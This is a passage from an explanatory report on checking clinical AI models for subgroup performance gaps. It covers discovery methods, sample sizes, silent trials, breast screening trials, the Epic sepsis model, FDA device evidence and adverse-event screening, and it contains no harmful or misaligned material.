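|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
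| *Recorded* | | | |
| Men | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Black patients | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Body mass index (BMI) over 40 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| *Discovered* | | | |
| A5: positive predictions | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10: positive predictions, pacemakers, beam from behind | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A4: support devices | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| A6: no description | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A14: support devices | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
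| A0: men with high BMI | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The groups were linked most strongly to acquisition factors, such as beam direction, viewing angle and the presence of tubes, and less strongly to sex, ethnicity and other diseases. Nobody could describe A6, and "unknown" appears in seven of the 15 descriptions. A4 and A14 have similar profiles, but their sensitivity differs by 0.24, so they must differ in some way that the records don't capture.

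A group's description can also mislead. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals could send patients with A0's characteristics for manual assessment, but a hospital that flagged every heavy man would probably flag mostly the wrong patients. Sensitivity was 0.48 in men and 0.47 in patients with a BMI over 40, much the same as for everyone. If it were 0.10 in very heavy men, it would have to be around 0.84 in very heavy women to produce the 0.47 average, assuming equal numbers of cases. It seems more likely that something else sets A0 apart.

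### How much of the gap is circular

Group A5 shows a problem with the headline range. Its main characteristic is that the model predicted an enlarged heart. Grouping images by the model's prediction gives a sensitivity of 1 for flagged images and 0 for unflagged ones, the largest possible gap, even if the model treats every kind of patient equally well. A5's sensitivity of 0.98 and specificity of 0.02 are close to what this grouping would produce.

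AUROC has the same problem. If a group contains only images with similar predictions, those predictions provide little basis for ranking the images, and the AUROC falls towards 0.5.

A rough correction is to leave out the four groups whose descriptions mention predictions. Sensitivity in the other 11 ranges from 0.10 to 0.50, a gap of 0.40 instead of 0.88. This is still nearly twice the 0.21 gap across recorded groups, but it may also be too large, since predictions helped form these 11 groups. Chance also widens the range when groups are small. A0's sensitivity has a margin of error of ±0.10.

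In an earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that the performance gap grew as they raised γ, the weight on predictions. They settled on γ = 10 for chest X-rays, just below the point where the groups became much less coherent. The 2026 article does not state the value of γ it used.

The fairest test would form the groups without using the model's predictions. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came close by clustering photographs of skin lesions on image features alone. AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across six groups, and could not be calculated for a seventh because it had no malignant lesions. But the features came from a network trained to make the same diagnosis, so they probably contained much of the same information as its predictions.

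There is better evidence that the method can find real groups. Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to X-rays, adding each more often when the patient had the disease. The clustering separated all four combinations of marks without any information about the marks, and accuracy in the discovered groups was close to the true figures. Real differences between patients are usually subtler than these marks.

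They also retrained the model to do better on one of the discovered groups, A10, which contained many images with pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could be due to chance.

### Searching patient records instead

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents AFISP, a method that describes every group in terms of recorded facts. Its developers, several of whom worked at the FDA, applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using data from 60,998 admissions to five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. The model imitated a real warning system, so the results don't show how well the real system works.

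The user first chooses the facts that may define a group. This study used 91, including more than 80 diagnoses, age, sex, hospital size and season of admission. AFISP then uses those facts to find the share of patients for whom the model's expected error is highest. The model's AUROC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%. The researchers chose the worst 10% for closer study because the AUROC there fell below 0.944, the score of a simpler model. A second algorithm produced rules describing these patients, using at most three facts each, and statistical tests removed rules with weak evidence.

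Thirteen groups remained. The model performed worst on 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by at least two facts, so checking one fact at a time would have missed them. Adding training data from the worst group improved the model's performance on it. But some of the low scores may reflect the patients more than the model, because it is harder to rank people who are all seriously ill than to tell them from healthy people.

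An exhaustive search of all 34,716 combinations of one or two facts found 748 bad groups, including the 13. Many overlapped heavily, and a person would have to review them all. In simulations with one planted bad group, exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, but AFISP ran much faster when there were many facts to consider.

Unlike with clustering, any hospital can look up patients with anaemia and lung disease and check the result. But AFISP can't find a group defined by a fact that isn't on the list. With carbamazepine, it might have identified Han Chinese patients, but not carriers of the gene. Subbaswamy and colleagues also warn that it can't find groups with few or no patients in the data. They had no data from outside the one network to confirm the 13 groups they found.

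Dolin and colleagues consider finding the affected group after a decline in performance an open problem. For now, it is probably sensible to monitor a short, fixed list of groups continuously and run a discovery method once or twice a year. A hospital could treat each discovered group as a reason to investigate, as drug regulators treat a signal. It would describe the group without referring to the model's predictions, check later patients who fit the description, and add the group to the list only if the performance gap persisted. The list has to stay short because every extra group brings more false alarms and each group needs enough cases.

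### How many cases a group needs

Suppose the hospital with the hypothetical X-ray model wants to know whether sensitivity in the minority group is below the 0.86 it expects. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shortfall. Sensitivity can be measured only in patients who have the condition.

If the true sensitivity is p and the hospital checks n cases, the share that the model flags will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To limit false alarms to 5%, the alarm line must be 1.645 standard deviations below the expected sensitivity, p₀. To detect a lower sensitivity, p₁, 80% of the time, the line must also be 0.842 standard deviations above p₁. Setting the two positions equal and solving for n gives

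n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

| True sensitivity in the minority | Cases needed | Time at 100 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 22 | About three months |
| 0.80 | 229 | Over two years |

Detecting the smaller shortfall takes about ten times as many cases, because the required sample size depends on the inverse square of the difference. During those two or more years, the model would miss about 14 more minority patients than it would at a sensitivity of 0.86.

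The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed when numbers are small, because the count of missed cases must be a whole number. An exact calculation for a sensitivity of 0.65 gives 28 cases, with an alarm at eight or more misses. Both calculations assume that the hospital looks at the results once and knows about every case the model missed, which is often the hardest part.

Finer groups quickly become impractical to monitor. If the hospital divides the minority by sex and four age bands, each of the eight groups has about 12 or 13 cases a year. A fall to 0.65 would then take nearly two years to detect, and a fall to 0.80 about 18 years.

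### Pooling hospitals and borrowing strength

Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their cases. Ten hospital groups of the same size would together have 1,000 minority cases a year and could detect a fall to 0.80 in about three months. They would need to use the same model version and threshold, and define the minority in the same way.

Pooling works if the model fails for these patients everywhere. If it fails at only one site, perhaps because of an old scanner, pooling makes the failure harder to detect. Suppose sensitivity for these patients is 0.65 at one of the ten hospitals and 0.86 at the rest. The pooled sensitivity is then 0.839, and by the formula, detecting the drop takes about 1,760 cases, or 21 months. The affected hospital could have detected it alone in three months. Hospitals that share data should therefore test their own figures as well as the combined ones.

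Statisticians can also borrow strength between groups, which means using the results for all groups to steady the estimate for a small one. The adjusted estimate is a weighted average:

adjusted sensitivity = w × (the group's own figure) + (1 − w) × (the overall figure)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own measured sensitivity, and τ is the standard deviation of true sensitivity across groups. A small group has a large s and so a small w, which pulls its estimate towards the average.

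Suppose the model flags 14 of 22 cases in a minority group, a sensitivity of 0.64, while its overall sensitivity is 0.85. If true sensitivity usually varies between groups by about 0.05, the weight on the group's own result, w, is 0.3, and the adjusted sensitivity is 0.79. If the group had 229 cases and the same raw sensitivity, w would be about 0.8 and the adjusted sensitivity would be 0.68.

This prevents a few unlucky cases from making a small group's results look terrible. But it also makes a small group with truly terrible results look nearly normal. The size of the adjustment depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a handful of groups. If τ were 0.10, the first adjusted figure would be about 0.72 instead of 0.79. A hospital that uses adjusted estimates to compare groups should keep the raw counts, such as 14 out of 22, next to them.

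## Releasing a clinical model in phases

A hospital can check how a model performs in each group on its list before any clinician sees the output. Researchers who have adapted the phases of drug trials to clinical models therefore leave the risky steps until later.

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposed five phases, numbered 0 to 4. Everyone who wrote it worked at IBM, which was then selling AI for health care. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, 2025) proposed four phases for hospitals putting a model to use. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes each of the four and notes that they also suit tools not classed as medical devices, such as software that drafts a doctor's notes.

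| Phase | Park and colleagues | You and colleagues | Who sees the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Study what users need, check the data, build the model and measure its accuracy | None | Developers |
| 1 | Set the threshold, try the model on real-world data, watch users work through simulated cases | Safety: run the model on past records or silently on live ones, look for bias, plan the workflow | Developers and test users (Park); the project team (You) |
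| 2 | Efficacy: let the intended users try the model in controlled conditions or a small pilot | Efficacy: run the model on live data, mostly in the background, and decide who will act on its output | Selected users (Park); few or no clinical staff (You) |
| 3 | Compare patients' outcomes with those under usual care | Effectiveness: use the model in several clinical settings and compare it with the existing standard of care | Clinicians who treat the patients |
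| 4 | Watch for harm and declining accuracy | Monitoring: track performance, safety and equity, then update the model or withdraw it | All users |

The proposals differ most in how early clinicians see the model's output. Park's group wants clinicians to use the model on simulated cases in phase 1, partly to find out whether they misread the display or trust it too much. You's group starts by running the model on real patients' data and keeps the output hidden. A hospital would do well to try both, since simulated cases won't reveal a broken data feed and a hidden run won't show whether the display is confusing. It could run them at the same time because neither puts patients at risk.

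### Deciding when to stop

Each phase of drug testing ends with a decision about whether to continue. This decision is less clearly defined in the phases for models. Park and colleagues give no explicit stopping rule, and Anbil and Khot mention only that monitoring can lead a hospital to drop an ineffective tool. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, goes further and proposes that hospitals set criteria for safety, benefit and fit with the workflow before a pilot starts. The hospital then expands, revises or stops the pilot.

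For the invented chest X-ray model, those criteria might look like this.

| Phase | What the hospital measures in each subgroup | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stored X-rays | Sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold | Eight or more misses in 28 minority cases |
| 2. Live X-rays, output hidden | The same, and the share of images that the model fails to process | The same, or far more failures in one group than in others |
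| 3. Output shown in some clinics | Cases that clinicians find and miss, with the model and without it | Clinicians find fewer cases with the model, overall or in any group large enough to judge |
| 4. Routine use | Sensitivity and specificity over time | A confirmed fall below the level the hospital accepted earlier |

The limit of eight misses in 28 cases keeps the risk of a false alarm below 5%. But a hospital that applied a 5% rule to ten separate groups could have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model were fine in all of them. This matters little in phase 1, because the hospital can pull more X-rays from storage and repeat the check, but in phase 3 a repeat might take another year.

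### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on data from current patients, but the people treating them do not see its output. Researchers record each output and later compare it with the reference diagnosis, the best available diagnosis for that patient.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, and estimates whether the child will need surgery for an obstruction. On stored images it had an AUROC of 0.90. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

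The team considered three possible causes: the new patients were younger, with a mean age of 35 weeks instead of 61; more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side; and the new images looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the model, the AUROC rose to about 0.85.

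The developers had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so they needed new patients to test the repair. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model also received age and side. If the hospital had gone straight from stored images to routine use, its surgeons would have received a warning about every infant.

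In the second trial, the team also checked subgroups by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was at least 0.95 in every group where the team could measure it. The team reports that specificity was above 0.50 throughout, although its own figure for swelling on the left is 0.48. Sensitivity for girls was 1.00, but it rests on six observations of obstructed kidneys, possibly from fewer than six girls. Even if all six were independent, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 0.61, which the published interval of 1.00 to 1.00 does not reflect.

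Few silent trials are this thorough. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed silent trials from around the world in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), they found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure. Some trials reported measures of little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist, but some members of the team belong to CANAIRI, a collaboration that is writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory. *Artificial intelligence in context*, which sets out the collaboration's case, lists local fairness checks among the uses of silent trials that hospitals tend to neglect.

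### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial shows whether the data arrive on time, how often inputs are missing and how many alerts staff would receive. But it provides no evidence of benefit, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out, because staff don't see the output and so can't act on it.

Suppose radiologists working alone find 80 of every 100 patients with a certain condition. A model flags 86 of the 100, including 76 of the 80 that the radiologists find. It therefore flags 10 patients whom they would miss and fails to flag 4 whom they would catch. If the radiologists act on all 10 extra flags and otherwise work as before, they find 90. But if they dismiss half of the extra flags as false alarms, and also grow careless about unflagged images and overlook the 4, they find 81, only one more than they would without the model.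 The silent trial would give a sensitivity of 0.86 in both situations.

Automation bias is excessive trust in a computer's output. One NHS team ran a chest X-ray system in "shadow mode", hiding its output from radiologists. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* lists the absence of automation bias among the safety advantages of this design. Hiding the output did prevent the bias during the trial, but it also prevented the team from learning how strong the bias would be afterwards.

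In a silent trial, the model's output is hidden from clinicians, so it can't affect the outcomes it is meant to predict. Once clinicians respond to a model, they may treat a flagged patient early and prevent the predicted outcome, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. The silent trial may be the last chance to measure the model's accuracy without that complication, so a hospital should keep the results as a baseline.

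### Trials in which clinicians use the model

Park and colleagues argue that phase 3 should compare clinicians who use the model with clinicians who don't. Testing the model against clinicians would be the right comparison only if the hospital planned to replace them with it.

Researchers can assign individual patients at random, as in most drug trials. The trouble is that a radiologist who has learned something from the model's output on one patient may read the next X-ray differently, even if that patient is in the control group. A cluster trial avoids this by randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals. It needs more patients, because those in the same hospital tend to resemble each other and each one adds less information. The usual correction is to divide the number of patients by

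1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 20 hospitals, 500 patients in each and a ρ of just 0.01, the divisor is about 6, so 10,000 patients provide as much information as 1,670 whom researchers had assigned individually. Subgroups in such a trial shrink too, though less severely, since each hospital contributes fewer patients to them.

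In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the model, in random order. This design makes it easier to recruit hospitals that already want the model, but the researchers have to separate the model's effect from everything else that changed during the rollout.

### Breast screening

Breast screening is one of the few areas where AI has evidence from every phase, although the evidence comes from different products. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, ranks breast screening and colonoscopy as having the strongest evidence of benefit among tasks where a system flags findings for a clinician.

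As in Toronto, good results on stored images were not enough to prepare Google's breast cancer screening system for live use. Google tested the system on 115,973 stored mammograms and then ran it on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites without letting it influence care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live run was technically feasible but revealed a shift in the data, so the thresholds needed recalibration.

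The largest step towards phase 3 was the Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the top score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

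The trial's results came in three steps. In an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, detection had not fallen. The second analysis covered cancers found at screening, and the final one counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Interval cancers matter most for judging safety because many of them are cancers that screening missed.

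| MASAI result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, safety analysis | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 0.805 | 0.738 |
| Sensitivity, women with extremely dense breasts | 0.711 | 0.600 |
| Specificity | 0.985 | 0.985 |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

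MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that it succeeded. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from a third lower to almost a fifth higher.

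The rise in sensitivity should also be interpreted with care. Researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. That total was 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI (6.4 + 1.55) and 6.76 without it. But random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. The control group presumably had about 1.2 more per 1,000 that went undetected, which would turn up at a later screening or never cause symptoms. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind leads to unnecessary treatment. Most of the extra cases found with AI were small, invasive tumours, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but longer follow-up is needed to know.

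Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity was higher with AI whatever the woman's age or breast density. The gain was 0.11 in women with extremely dense breasts, which is encouraging because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. But this estimate is imprecise, because fewer than 800 of the more than 100,000 women in the trial had cancer. If women with extremely dense breasts accounted for a tenth of those cancers, the margin of error on their gain would be about ±0.21. That is too wide to establish that AI helps these women at all, let alone that it helps them more than others.

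In Germany, the PRAIM study looked at routine use of a different product in 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares double reading with and without AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without. The gain in detection is close to MASAI's despite the different country and workflow, which makes it more credible.

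But PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, and if they used it more often for certain kinds of mammogram, the two groups of women would differ from the start. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. The detection rates also don't measure missed cancers. Even this study is small for checking results in minorities, since a minority making up 5% of the women would have had about 87 cancers in the AI group and 58 in the other.

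### The Epic sepsis model

By contrast, hundreds of hospitals adopted a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had published a large test of it. Epic, the largest American maker of electronic health record software, had offered the model to its customers.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model at their hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold the hospital used, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. A silent trial of a few months would have revealed these problems.

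*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of a model that declined over time and says that it identified only 7% of sepsis cases. Neither point fits the Michigan study well. One test at one hospital can't distinguish a model that got worse from one that never worked there. The 7% refers to patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. This figure is low, but it is more useful than sensitivity because it measures how many patients the alerts might have helped.

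Epic released a reworked model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That year, researchers published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical tests of AI systems, and other guidelines have followed for accuracy studies and prediction models. Fosset and colleagues note that the FDA now expects monitoring after release. However, American hospitals can still use a model they have built themselves without FDA certification, as Anbil and Khot point out, and nobody has to run a silent trial first.

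### How much evidence authorised devices have

FDA authorisation doesn't mean a model has gone through the equivalent of a Phase III trial. Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025 and searched for matching trials and publications.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
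| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The search probably missed some trials, such as those in registers outside the United States or those that don't name the product, but it would have to have missed an implausible number to change the overall result. Some devices also hardly need an outcome trial. For software that speeds up a scan, good images can be enough to show its value.

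The main reason is how these devices reach the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), an earlier count of 691 devices, found that 97% had used a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company doesn't always have to supply new clinical evidence, and the older product may not have had much either.

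Lin's team also checked the public summaries of the FDA's decisions for subgroup results. Only 60 of the 691 summaries reported performance separately for any group, and 17 did so by race or ethnicity. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. In a sample that size, a group making up 5% of participants would have included about 15 people, counting both those with the disease and those without it. The share of summaries with subgroup results rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones.

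*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether devices with less evidence cause more problems. Of the 903 devices it followed, 43 had been recalled by August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

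On these numbers, chance alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. But the devices also differ in other ways, above all in whether they include hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with a machine and 2.1% of those that are software alone. After adjusting for such features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical combined device had a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it had none. The 95% intervals, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, overlap almost entirely.

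The researchers nevertheless conclude that missing information about studies is associated with a higher risk of recall, but the link remains unsettled. Their hazard ratio is 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, and they accept an 80% probability of a real increase as evidence, which is a low threshold. Their model could also understate the effect because it adjusts for problems that users reported after release. If a lack of testing leads to more problems, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment would remove part of the effect they were looking for.

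Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy. Lin's reasons for recalls include a weak battery, a cracked handle and scans that went to the wrong patient's file, and Lin lists low sensitivity as the reason for only one device. A model that misses disease in a minority could stay on the market for years without a recall, because somebody would first have to notice the misses.

### One trial or repeated local checks

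Some researchers doubt that more trials like MASAI would provide conclusive evidence about a clinical model. Fosset and colleagues give two main reasons. A randomised trial often takes several years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Its result also depends on the patients, equipment and practices of the participating hospitals, so it may not hold elsewhere.

MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara, illustrates the first problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version would send more of the screen-detected cancers to a second radiologist, which seems like an improvement,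 but no trial as large as MASAI has tested it.

In 2023, Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Nature Medicine* called recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and retests it at intervals. They argued that a model's success at one hospital that had no part in its development is weak evidence of how it will perform at another hospital, or at the same one a year later, although researchers usually trust a model more after such a test. The Toronto and NHS silent trials support their argument, since both revealed local faults that tests on stored images had missed.

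Local checks measure whether a model's output is accurate, but a model can stay accurate after it has stopped being useful. Fosset and colleagues give the example of clinicians who gradually change their routines until alerts no longer lead to action. Learning whether patients are better off still requires comparing care with the model to care without it, preferably with random assignment.

So the two approaches work better together. A large trial can show that clinicians who see the model's output find more disease or treat it better. Another hospital can then check whether the model is about as accurate on its own patients as it was in the trial, and whether its staff will use the model similarly. If both hold, the trial's result is likely to apply there. If the model has changed a lot, or the hospital uses it with one radiologist where the trial had two, the trial is a much weaker guide.

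Subgroup checks are harder for small hospitals. One that takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year would see about 100 patients with the invented model's target condition, enough for a reasonable yearly check of overall sensitivity, but only five of them would belong to the 5% minority. The hospital would need more than five years to collect the 28 cases for the simplest subgroup test, and by then it would probably have a different model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI holds up after development. The evidence from live use was concentrated in high-income countries and in radiology, which leaves the least outside evidence for the hospitals that would struggle most to run their own checks.

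## Collecting and screening reports of harm

A small hospital that can't test a model on enough of its own patients could at least hear about the model's failures elsewhere. Drug regulators have shared this kind of information since 1968, when WHO set up an international monitoring programme after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The programme still relies mainly on spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected adverse events from clinicians, patients or drug makers.

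### From the clinic to the database

Suppose an 80-year-old woman develops hepatitis a week after she starts an antibiotic, and her doctor suspects the drug. In the United States, the doctor can fill in the FDA's MedWatch form or tell the manufacturer, which must pass serious cases on to the agency. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the hepatitis. The report gives the drug's name, dose, batch number and dates of use. It also gives the reason for taking the drug, the patient's other medicines, the course of the reaction and the reporter's details.

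A coder then translates the doctor's words into terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that "inflamed liver" and "hepatitis" count as the same event. Each preferred term, MedDRA's basic unit, stands for a single medical concept. MedDRA groups related preferred terms into broader categories, up to whole organ systems.

The choice of level can affect whether screening detects a problem. Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues (2017) point out in *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* that a contaminated drug might produce reports of anaphylactic reactions, swelling under the skin and slow heartbeat all at once. If software screens each term separately, every count may be too low to attract attention. MedDRA therefore includes ready-made sets of terms for topics such as severe allergy.

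For years, American drug reports went into the FAERS database, and European ones go into EudraVigilance. National centres also send reports to VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for WHO. VigiBase holds more than 35 million reports from at least 130 countries, according to *Peripheral Neuropathy Associated With Proteasome Inhibitors and Immunomodulatory Drugs*. The patient, the doctor and the company may each report the same case, so software looks for likely duplicates before anyone counts the reports.

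The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases covering products ranging from vaccines to pet food. In March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports as they come in instead of every quarter.

### Screening for disproportionality

Nobody can read 35 million reports, so software picks out combinations of drug and event that deserve a closer look. It searches for disproportionality, which means that an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

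PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports on the drug that mention the event, and b is the number that do not. The letters c and d stand for the same two counts for all other drugs.

A common rule flags a drug-event combination if it has at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. A chi-squared statistic that high roughly means that chance is unlikely to explain the excess. The example below uses an invented drug to show how the PRR works.

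| | Reports on the drug | Reports on other drugs | PRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 1,000 name the event | 200 of 99,000 | 9.9 | 6.3 to 15.6 |
| Women | 18 of 400 | 120 of 49,600 | 18.6 | 11.5 to 30 |
| Men | 2 of 600 | 80 of 49,400 | 2.1 | 0.5 to 8.4 |

The drug easily meets the rule's criteria overall and in women. There are only two reports in men, and the interval includes 1, so these figures are compatible with no excess. As in drug trials, this alone does not show that men and women differ, but an interaction test on the logarithms of the two ratios does give evidence of a difference (z = 2.9, p ≈ 0.004). The ratio in women is about nine times that in men, though the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40.

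The European Medicines Agency uses the reporting odds ratio, a measure closely related to the PRR, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*. The odds ratio is ad/bc, which is 10.1 for the invented drug. When an event is rare, the two measures are nearly equal.

Both are unreliable when counts are small. If a database would be expected to contain 0.01 reports of some combination, a single report makes the observed number 100 times the expected one. Bayesian methods correct for this by pulling extreme ratios towards 1, and they pull hardest when there are few reports. Uppsala's version, the information component, does it by adding half a report to both numbers:

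IC = log₂[(observed + ½) / (expected + ½)]

For the single report, the ratio of observed to expected reports drops from 100 to 2.9 before the logarithm is taken. It drops only from 100 to 80 for a combination with 200 reports where 2 were expected, and from 2.0 to 1.7 for men on the invented drug. The other well-known Bayesian method, the multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker, uses the whole database to set how much to shrink each ratio. Neither method corrects for bias in who reports.

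Any measure based on all the reports to date will also be slow to show a sudden change. Pinheiro and colleagues tried to detect such changes in EudraVigilance with software that forecasts each month's count of reports from the previous six months and raises an alert when the actual count is well above the forecast. In a test on 13 past problems, it detected all five quality defects, including a contaminated blood thinner, and two of three cases of abuse, but only one of five medication errors. At best, 1.3% of its alerts concerned one of these known problems.

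A combination that passes human review becomes a signal, which is evidence of a possible new harm strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove cause. Most combinations don't pass, so reviewers spend much of their time on false alarms.

### Searching for groups at risk

Regulators usually look for a drug's harms first and ask later who is most at risk. In *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020) searched directly for the groups most at risk, screening 15.4 million VigiBase reports by age, sex, body mass index, pregnancy, underlying condition, country and region.

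A combination of drug, event and group had to pass two tests. The event had to be reported disproportionately often with the drug in the group but not in the database as a whole, and the ratio of observed to expected reports had to be at least twice as high in the group as elsewhere. To limit false alarms, the researchers used a 99.9% interval for most groups instead of the usual 95%.

They reviewed 354 of the resulting combinations, examined 19 in depth and published seven as signals.

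| Drug | Suspected reaction | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone | Hepatitis | 75 and older |
| Levofloxacin | Muscle jerks | 75 and older |
| Omalizumab | Anaphylactic shock | Women |
| Aflibercept | Blood clots in the legs and lungs | Men |
| Esomeprazole | Breast enlargement | Obese adults |
| Selegiline | Low blood sugar | Underweight adults |
| Glibenclamide | Palpitations | Patients in Asia |

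Six of the seven reactions were already known, and the new information was who might be most at risk. The reviewers suggested a biological mechanism for every signal, but mechanisms are easier to suggest after seeing the data. For aflibercept, they proposed that men and women differ in the amount of a protein that the drug blocks, although an analysis during the drug's development had found no clinically relevant sex difference in blood levels of the drug.

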